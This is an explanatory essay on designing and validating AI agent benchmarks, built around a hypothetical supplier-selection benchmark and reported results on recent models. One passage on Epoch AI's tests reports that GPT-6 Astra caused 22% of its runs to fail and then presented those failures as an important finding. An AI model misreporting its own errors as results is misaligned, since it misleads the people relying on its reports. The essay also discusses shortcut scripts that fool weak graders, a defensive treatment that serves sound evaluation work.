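| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026) | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% | – |

These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.5 looked nearly equal to professionals on GDPval, where it had won or tied 84.9% of comparisons in April 2026, but very far behind them on the freelance projects, so a high score on one test is a poor predictor of the score on the other. GDPval consists mostly of office documents, while many of the freelance projects need specialist software for design, sound or video.

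The LLM judge in the table overestimated both models by a factor of two to three. The Center for AI Safety had set the judge's pass mark using earlier models, for which the judge's overall pass rate matched that of the human judges. The judge apparently gave newer models' work higher scores than it deserved. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90, but a builder who uses an LLM judge needs to check it against people again whenever a new generation of models appears.

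Agents' success on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose, so difficulty levels based on hours would not predict which projects of this kind an agent can do.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first in October, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

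In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The test is small, covers one employer and excludes work that the models have mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models failed every remaining task, so the scores alone don't show this progress.

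METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reported that models designed new evaluations of AI systems in one task, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models were improving, though, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

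One explanation for the weakness is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. This is easier for code and mathematics than for choosing a research question, whose value may not become clear for years. Tasks that are easy to check this way are also easy to include in a benchmark. Developers can therefore improve models fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover best, even if no benchmark task enters the training data.

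In a benchmark of supplier choices, every task has a known best answer, so the decision-making score can't show how an agent would decide which supplier to trust for the next five years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real work often involves other people, goals that change along the way and disagreement about whether the result is good. He notes that companies struggle to judge human workers in these situations too.

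### How much of the improvement is real

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that much of the improvement is real. On the Remote Labor Index, where human judges apply a standard that early agents almost never met, the best automation rate rose about sixfold within a year. Some of that rise came from better scaffolds and larger budgets. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work. But buyers can use better scaffolds too, so the rise reflects a gain in what agents can do, though not purely in the models.

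The merge study contains similar evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure, so a developer could not have produced that gain by optimizing for the test score.

Scores can also fall on new tasks while the ranking stays useful. In a 2019 study, Recht and colleagues found that image classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on a new set of images but kept nearly the same order. Models that had gained more on the old images also gained more on the new ones. Patel and colleagues mistakenly cite this study as an example of rankings that change on new data. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to overfitting from a decade of work on the old set.

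Image classifiers in 2019 had not been trained on test answers from the internet, so the comparison with language models is imperfect. It does show that a public test can remain useful after heavy reuse. For agents, the evidence suggests that large gains between generations of models usually reflect better abilities, while a difference of a few points between two current models may come from contamination or selection. An absolute score is a poor estimate of the share of real work an agent can do.

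### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards reward agents whose results hold up outside the original tasks. They suggest three tests. The first holds back a random part of the benchmark. The second ranks agents on some subjects and checks whether the ranking holds on another, such as whether a ranking on chillers holds for pumps. The third rewords the requests, renames equipment, shifts dates or adds irrelevant details without changing the right answer.

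Someone building the supplier benchmark could hold back a quarter of the chair tasks, test the same agents on buying laboratory equipment, and rewrite "200 office chairs" as "seating for 200 staff".

Patel and colleagues define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and on the new ones. That is a property of the benchmark, so it can't rank individual agents. For that purpose they propose a second formula:

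PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank across the new tests − γ × spread of scores across tasks

The weights α, β and γ would come from data, but nobody has estimated them yet. If tasks are pass or fail, the last term would penalise an agent that passes 70% of them but not one that passes 20%. This is because Patel and colleagues measure the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter of the way from the bottom and from the top. That range is 1 for an agent that passes 70% of the tasks and 0 for one that passes 20% or 80%.

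Patel and colleagues list conditions that should hold if their position is right, and they promise to publish it as refuted if a controlled experiment shows that the conditions fail. For example, the rank correlation between the original and new tasks should be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. The ten best agents under their formula should also overlap by less than 85% with the ten best by average score. Both conditions are too easy to meet:

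- If each set of tasks has a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between them would be only about 0.7 even if every agent's true ability carried over perfectly.
- If one agent in the top ten changes, the two lists share nine names out of eleven. This is an overlap of 82%, so a single swap is enough.

Patel and colleagues say that the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position. They ran no new experiments, and much of their argument rests on 14 unpublished reports, several of them student projects at Columbia University, about a single industrial benchmark. They also have no data connecting benchmark rankings to results in real use, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many false alarms it raises. All three of their tests compare one set of test tasks with another, so a benchmark could pass them and still be a poor guide for a purchasing department.

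The idea is still worth using in a simpler form, in which a benchmark builder publishes the scores on the original tasks, on reworded tasks and on a new subject side by side, without weighting them. To estimate how well these scores predict performance in real work, the builder also needs a company willing to share results from agents it has used.

### Private tasks, new tasks and new metrics

Keeping tasks private is the most direct defence against contamination and training on similar tasks. Zapier keeps its 600 tasks private, and OpenAI now favours privately written tests for the same reason. The drawback is that outsiders can't check fully private tasks, whereas auditors found the faults in τ-bench and WebArena by reading the tasks. The company that wrote the benchmark may also sell products whose reputation depends on the results.

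Private tasks don't stay entirely private either. When an evaluator tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the text of every task passes through those servers, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's promise not to train on it. Developers who can submit as often as they like can also use a private test to pick their best-scoring version. Choosing the best of 20 versions inflates the score by the same amount whether or not the tasks are visible. Limiting submissions reduces this effect.

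A compromise is to publish some tasks and hide the rest, drawing both groups at random from the same pool. Outsiders can audit the public tasks, and a gap between the public and hidden scores is evidence of overfitting. But small gaps are hard to detect. At a success rate of around 50%, distinguishing a five-point gap from chance takes about 800 tasks in each group, and few agent benchmarks are that large.

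With **rolling tasks**, the benchmark's builder replaces old tasks with new ones, for example every few months. Models can't have seen a task that did not exist when their training ended. But the new tasks may be harder or easier, so the builder has to run some of the same agents on old and new tasks to keep both sets on one difficulty scale. This gets harder when developers withdraw older models.

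New tasks are also expensive if builders measure difficulty by how long people take. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the task starts to become outdated as soon as the builder publishes it. Estimating difficulty from agents' results is cheaper, but several agents must attempt every new batch repeatedly.

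**Changing the metrics** reduces the benefit of training an agent for any one of them. A benchmark builder could use ARBOR's rule and drop a rubric item once every agent passes it or once it no longer tracks success on the whole task. Scores from different versions can then be compared only if saved runs are regraded with the new metrics. Regrading works only if the logs contain what those metrics need, which is another reason to store complete logs.

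A benchmark builder who changes metrics after seeing the results can change which agent wins, even with good intentions. Builders can limit this risk by publishing in advance the rule for replacing a metric, without revealing the next metric.

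## Builders' reports: setting difficulty and assembling the benchmark

Builders of agent benchmarks describe similar steps. They state the claim that the score should support, collect tasks from real jobs, and label each task with the capability it tests and its intended difficulty. Then they pilot the tasks on agents and people, repair or drop the faulty ones, decide how to score them, publish results with their uncertainty, and replace tasks as they age.

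### The claim

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published two posts on evaluation in November 2026. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) lists choosing the claim before checking the grader, reporting uncertainty and deciding what to make public. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) adds that builders have to check whether the results support the claim.

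A supplier benchmark might support the claim that a high-scoring agent can recommend an office-goods supplier, from up to fifty options, to a company with a written purchasing policy, without anyone correcting it along the way. Some tasks therefore need fifty suppliers, no task involves negotiation, and the benchmark should report pass^3 instead of pass@3.

Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about edge cases, and that writing the tests settles the disagreement. In a supplier search task, the builder has to decide what the agent should do when no supplier meets every condition.

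### Tasks from real work

Most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were jobs that a contributor had needed to do at work, according to Bercovich's *Good Benchmarks* (2026). He rejects tasks that are merely interesting, because a professional has to recognise the task as part of the job. For *JoyFrontBench* (2026), researchers interviewed more than 30 engineers and analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com about websites they needed. A language model removed confidential details and any dependence on internal systems, three reviewers checked the result, and a coding model built each site so that someone could try it by hand. The team froze its 100 problems after these checks. Removing the internal systems makes the tasks easy to share, but leaves out the work of connecting a website to a company's databases.

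For the supplier benchmark, the builder could ask purchasing staff for orders they have completed and the folders they used. The builder has to change names and prices but should keep the duplicate quotes and outdated price lists, since they are part of what makes the job hard.

Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that domain experts should write or at least specify the tasks. Bercovich agrees that experts are needed but finds that they can rarely certify a task on their own, because they would have to foresee the many ways an agent could reach the answer or cheat. In an earlier generation of Terminal-Bench, randomly assigned reviewers tidied up tasks whose basic idea was bad. He now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have built tasks before. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering software, experts set the goals and acceptance criteria,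 and AI helps write the graders. A task enters the benchmark only after a joint review of its instruction, starting files, reference solution and grader.

### Labels and intended difficulty

A builder who writes tasks first and sorts them later may find that nearly all of them are easy. In the benchmark that accompanies *WebCoder* (2026), a specification fixes each task's difficulty tier before an AI agent drafts it, which gave 15 regular tasks and 25 challenging ones. A plan for the supplier benchmark could look like this:

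| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Five suppliers, one quote each | Forty irrelevant files and an expired quote | Fifty suppliers, three conflicting price lists |
| Decision (facts supplied) | One order and a price limit | One order under a budget and a policy | Two orders that share a budget, with volume discounts |
| Memo (facts and choice supplied) | Half a page for one manager | Two pages with reasons | Two readers with different concerns |

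The difficulty levels that builders assign are guesses until agents attempt the tasks. Counting a task's checkpoints is a poor substitute for testing it with agents. *FrontierFinance* (2026) placed finance questions on one difficulty scale, and the number of rubric items explained only about half of the variation in the questions' difficulty ranks.

Bercovich also warns against difficulty unrelated to the capability being tested. Some task authors delete words from a working instruction until agents fail. Others demand a complicated output format, or join many small jobs into one long task. A supplier task that never says whether the $40,000 includes freight is also artificially hard, unless the agent can ask the manager or find the rule in the folder.

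### The frontier difficulty band

Steunebrink also argues that tasks should lie inside the "frontier difficulty band", which in practice means that the best current agents pass them on some attempts and fail on others.

Under the Rasch model, a task that an agent passes between 25% and 75% of the time gives at least three quarters as much information about that agent as a perfectly matched task. This band is 2.2 logits wide, so if two agents' abilities differ by more than that, no task lies in the band for both. A benchmark aimed only at the frontier therefore ranks the leading agents well and weaker ones badly, which is a drawback for a company considering a small, cheap model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the band also moves. Leading agents that pass a task 25% of the time today will pass it 75% of the time once their ability has risen by 2.2 logits.

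For the supplier benchmark, a sensible compromise is to match the hard level to the strongest agents and keep the easier levels for the rest.

Tasks in the band have become harder to write. According to Epoch AI, hard tests used to consist of text-only questions that are easy to grade, take experts a few hours and favour experts over AI. It recommends giving up at least one of these properties, though this takes more time and money. The supplier memo is not easy to grade, and a purchase that unfolds over several weeks would take experts more than a few hours.

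### Piloting the test before the agents

The Hugging Face guide recommends testing an evaluation before using it to test models. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the guide's worked example, in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra (measurements of scattered light) from graphene samples. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in each spectrum and calculate a ratio that indicates defects.

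The guide describes a script written to skip the fitting and read off the height of each peak instead. It got the expected ratio in all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The revised grader also checks the fitted values for each peak.

The supplier task has a similar weakness. Supplier C has the middle price of the five, so a script that always picks the middle price passes without reading any certificates. The builder can vary the position of the right answer across tasks and grade the saved table of facts. In a small set of trial runs, the reference solution should pass, while an empty submission and a few scripts like this one should fail.

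Bercovich runs agent trials in batches of five and reads the failed runs to see what they have in common. He checks whether agents fail at the point the task's author said would be hard. In the Raman example, 11 of the 13 failures by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had no result file, and only two came from bad fitting. The score alone would have suggested that the model was bad at fitting curves.

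Here are some invented pilot results for draft supplier tasks, with five attempts by each of two agents and one by each of three professional buyers:

| Draft task | Strong agent | Weaker agent | Buyers | What the logs show | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five suppliers, tidy folder | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/3 | One arithmetic slip | Keep as easy |
| Expired quote among forty files | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3/3 | Failed runs used the expired quote | Keep as medium |
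| Fifty suppliers, conflicting price lists | 0/5 | 0/5 | 2/3 | Agents stop searching too early | Keep as hard |
| Certificate on a page that never loads | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/3 | Every run stops at that page | Repair |
| Freight missing from the budget rule | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/3 | Agents and buyers read the rule differently | Rewrite |
| Two orders that share a budget | 1/5 | 0/5 | 3/3 | Agents misread a badly formatted discount table | Fix the table and rerun |

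Agents failed every attempt at the fifty-supplier task and the task with the broken page. The buyers' results and the logs show that only the fifty-supplier task is worth keeping. The last task was meant to test a hard decision but mostly tests whether agents can read a messy table.

Five attempts are enough to find faults but not to set a task's difficulty level. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time in the long run has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five attempts.

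### Repairing and dropping tasks

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) concludes that a task every agent fails may deserve to be kept, repaired, excluded or marked as unresolved, and that builders should publish the unresolved cases. Bercovich suggests two experiments for doubtful tasks. One is to temporarily add hints to the instruction, such as the method to use. If a well-guided agent still fails, the grader may be faulty. The other is to add the one fact that people disagree about. If the task then goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that fact.

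Strict screening left Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* with 82 of 6,627 candidate tasks from 54 existing benchmarks. Its builders found it harder to tell difficult tasks from broken ones than to find difficult tasks.

Screening for difficulty can distort the results. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be told apart, so it kept the simulated workplaces where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had done worst. As with BrowseComp's screen, these three models should do somewhat better on a second try, so builders should not reuse the pilot runs as final scores. The selected tasks may also favor other models, whose weaknesses played no part in the selection. Builders can reduce this problem by screening with models that will not appear in the final table.

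The team also removed 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse or ask for missing information, because such tasks need a person to answer. A decision-making benchmark that did the same would leave out an important kind of decision.

### Scoring

Bercovich would reject any task whose grading is subjective. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a similar rule for *Agents' Last Exam*, their benchmark of professional work. They send a task back for redesign if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. These rules suit search and most decisions but would exclude much of content creation.

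Steunebrink instead recommends testing rubrics against human judges and running control submissions whose proper scores the builder already knows. For the supplier memo, the controls could be a good memo by a real buyer, the same memo with the wrong freight charge, a fluent memo that recommends supplier A, and a blank page. A judge that scores the fluent memo above the plain, correct one is not ready to use.

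Many tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* have a gate, a yes-or-no check that the work must pass before the grader scores its quality. If the gate were the choice of supplier, a well-written memo recommending A, the wrong choice, would get zero. That is a reasonable total, but for a capability profile the builder should apply the gate only to the total, because a zero for writing would make a bad decision look like poor writing.

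### How many tasks?

Suppose the finished benchmark has 100 tasks, split over three capabilities and three difficulty levels. Each of the nine cells then holds about 11 tasks. The 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on n tasks is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 50% and n = 11, the margin is about 30 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be between 20% and 80%. A margin of 10 points requires n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 tasks per cell and 864 in all.

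A statistical model can reduce this number by pooling the levels. Suppose the levels are 1.5 logits apart and an agent's ability matches the middle one. The Rasch model predicts success rates of 82%, 50% and 18%. All 33 tasks for a capability help estimate a single ability, and together they supply about 6 units of information. The standard error is therefore 0.41 logits, or a margin of about 19 points at the middle level.

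| Method | Tasks per cell | Tasks in all | Margin at the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate success rates | 11 | 100 | 30 points |
| One Rasch ability per capability | 11 | 100 | 19 points |
| Separate success rates | 96 | 864 | 10 points |
| One Rasch ability per capability | 44 | 396 | 10 points |

Pooling thus saves more than half of the tasks, but it depends on three assumptions:

- **The difficulties are already known.** The builder needs earlier runs by other agents to estimate them, and errors in those estimates widen the margin.
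- **One ability describes the agent at every level.** Agentick's results broke this assumption, and small cells can't reveal the problem. If the model predicts 18% at the hard level, an agent that passes four of 11 tasks (36%) is still within the range of chance.
- **The tasks are independent.** If a builder makes four variants of each purchase and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 96 tasks are worth only about 38. This affects separate success rates just as much.

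The builder could also pool across capabilities, assuming that an agent's three abilities are usually close. If they typically differ by about 0.5 logits, pooling shrinks the 19-point margin only to about 17 points. It does this by pulling the three scores towards each other, which defeats much of the purpose of reporting them separately.

Bercovich says that some of the best Terminal-Bench tasks took well over forty hours each, and concludes that most benchmarks would be better off with fewer, better tasks. At forty hours each, 864 tasks would take about 35,000 hours and 396 would take about 16,000. For a small team, having fewer tasks means reporting fewer cells. With 100 tasks, it can publish one ability estimate per capability, with its margin of error, and leave out the nine separate success rates.

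### What to publish

An agent's score should be reported with its margin of error, scaffold and time limit. PyTorchKR reports an audit in which changing the scaffold cut an OpenAI model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, though the gap shrank when the agents had more time. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends reporting results for each quarter of the difficulty range, which shows whether a new agent has improved on hard tasks or only on tasks that were already easy.

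The Hugging Face guide proposes that builders who keep their tasks private still publish the software that runs the test, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. Outside checks are rare even where they are possible. One study the guide cites found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source.

### Tiers and rotation in *Agents' Last Exam*

*Agents' Last Exam* (June 2026) applies many of these steps on a large scale. Its tasks cover 55 fields, and more than 250 professionals contributed, often by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each proposal goes through a first review, a trial run by engineers and a final review by experts, who check that the grader is neither too strict nor too lenient.

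Sun and colleagues released only 150 of the 1,490 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, about every six months private tasks replace retired ones to form a new public set, and the official leaderboard uses hidden tasks.

The public tasks form three overlapping tiers. Near-Term holds tasks that current agents can partly do, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam holds those that most agents never pass. These are some of the pass rates in the paper, which the team revised in October 2026:

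| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | All | Last-Exam, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 11.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 32.1% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 26.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 3.1 |

The 2.6% corresponds to a single task, so pass rates in the hardest tier can't rank these agents. Partial credit separates them better. The tiers are only partly a difficulty scale, because the middle one is defined by breadth. The other two depend on what agents could do at the time, so the tasks in them would change as agents improve.

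Scores have since risen. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard with a pass rate of 38.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2% and GPT-6 Sol with 32.2%. These rates fit 58, 52 and 49 passes out of the 152 tasks in the paper's table, so a comparison with the earlier 24.0% seems fair. They are overall rates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the hardest tier. In mid-November, LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page listed a best partial-credit score of 75.8 on version 1.1, which has 122 tasks, compared with 63.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 on Snorkel AI's page. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are not among the top three on Snorkel AI's page.

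### Generating new tasks automatically

Rotation needs a steady supply of new tasks, which language models can help to write. *A Matter of TASTE* (May 2026) presents a method that starts with a sequence of tools, whereas task writers normally invent a story first and then work out which tools the agent needs. A simple statistical model proposes sequences, a language model marks each as plausible or not, and the statistical model uses these marks to improve its proposals. The system groups similar sequences and keeps one from each group. A language model then writes a customer, a request and a database around each one kept.

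To check that a task is solvable, another agent attempts it with scrambled and incomplete hints. The last stage raises the difficulty by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative and by adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

The researchers used TASTE to write new airline, shop and telecom tasks for τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from between 82% and 94% on the original tasks, which was near saturation, to between 28% and 61% on the new ones, which is in the useful band. The new tasks also increased coverage, requiring agents to use more than twice as many different combinations of tools. But the lower scores don't show that every new task is hard for a good reason. A task with a vague customer is fair if the agent can get the missing fact by asking, but otherwise it has the artificial difficulty that Bercovich warns about.

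Hitting a chosen difficulty is harder than lowering a score. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, tested this in September. They gave an agent an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the target model. The agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that would bring out the same behaviour. The target model then tried the new task six times, and the task counted as well pitched if it passed between one and four times. The score multiplies three parts:

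score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has a disqualifying defect, such as a leaked answer or an old problem with new names, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. Quality measures how many of the target model's known behaviours the new task brings out.

| Author of the tasks | In the band | Of those, no disqualifying defect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
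| Kimi-K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.6% | 100% | 0.139 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.097 |

No agent reached 0.20, mainly because 75% to 85% of the tasks missed the band. DeepSeek V4 Pro hit it most often, but usually by staying too close to the original task. The test did not include the strongest current models. Giving the best agent four times as long raised its score substantially but hardly changed the cost of each usable task.

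Luo and colleagues wanted tasks for training one model, whereas a benchmark needs tasks that distinguish between many models. Their yield is still useful for estimating how much work automation takes. If about 21% of drafts fall within the band, a builder who needs 396 supplier tasks would have to generate about 1,900 drafts and run more than 11,000 pilot attempts. Someone would then have to read the remaining tasks, because a pass rate inside the band doesn't rule out a broken grader.
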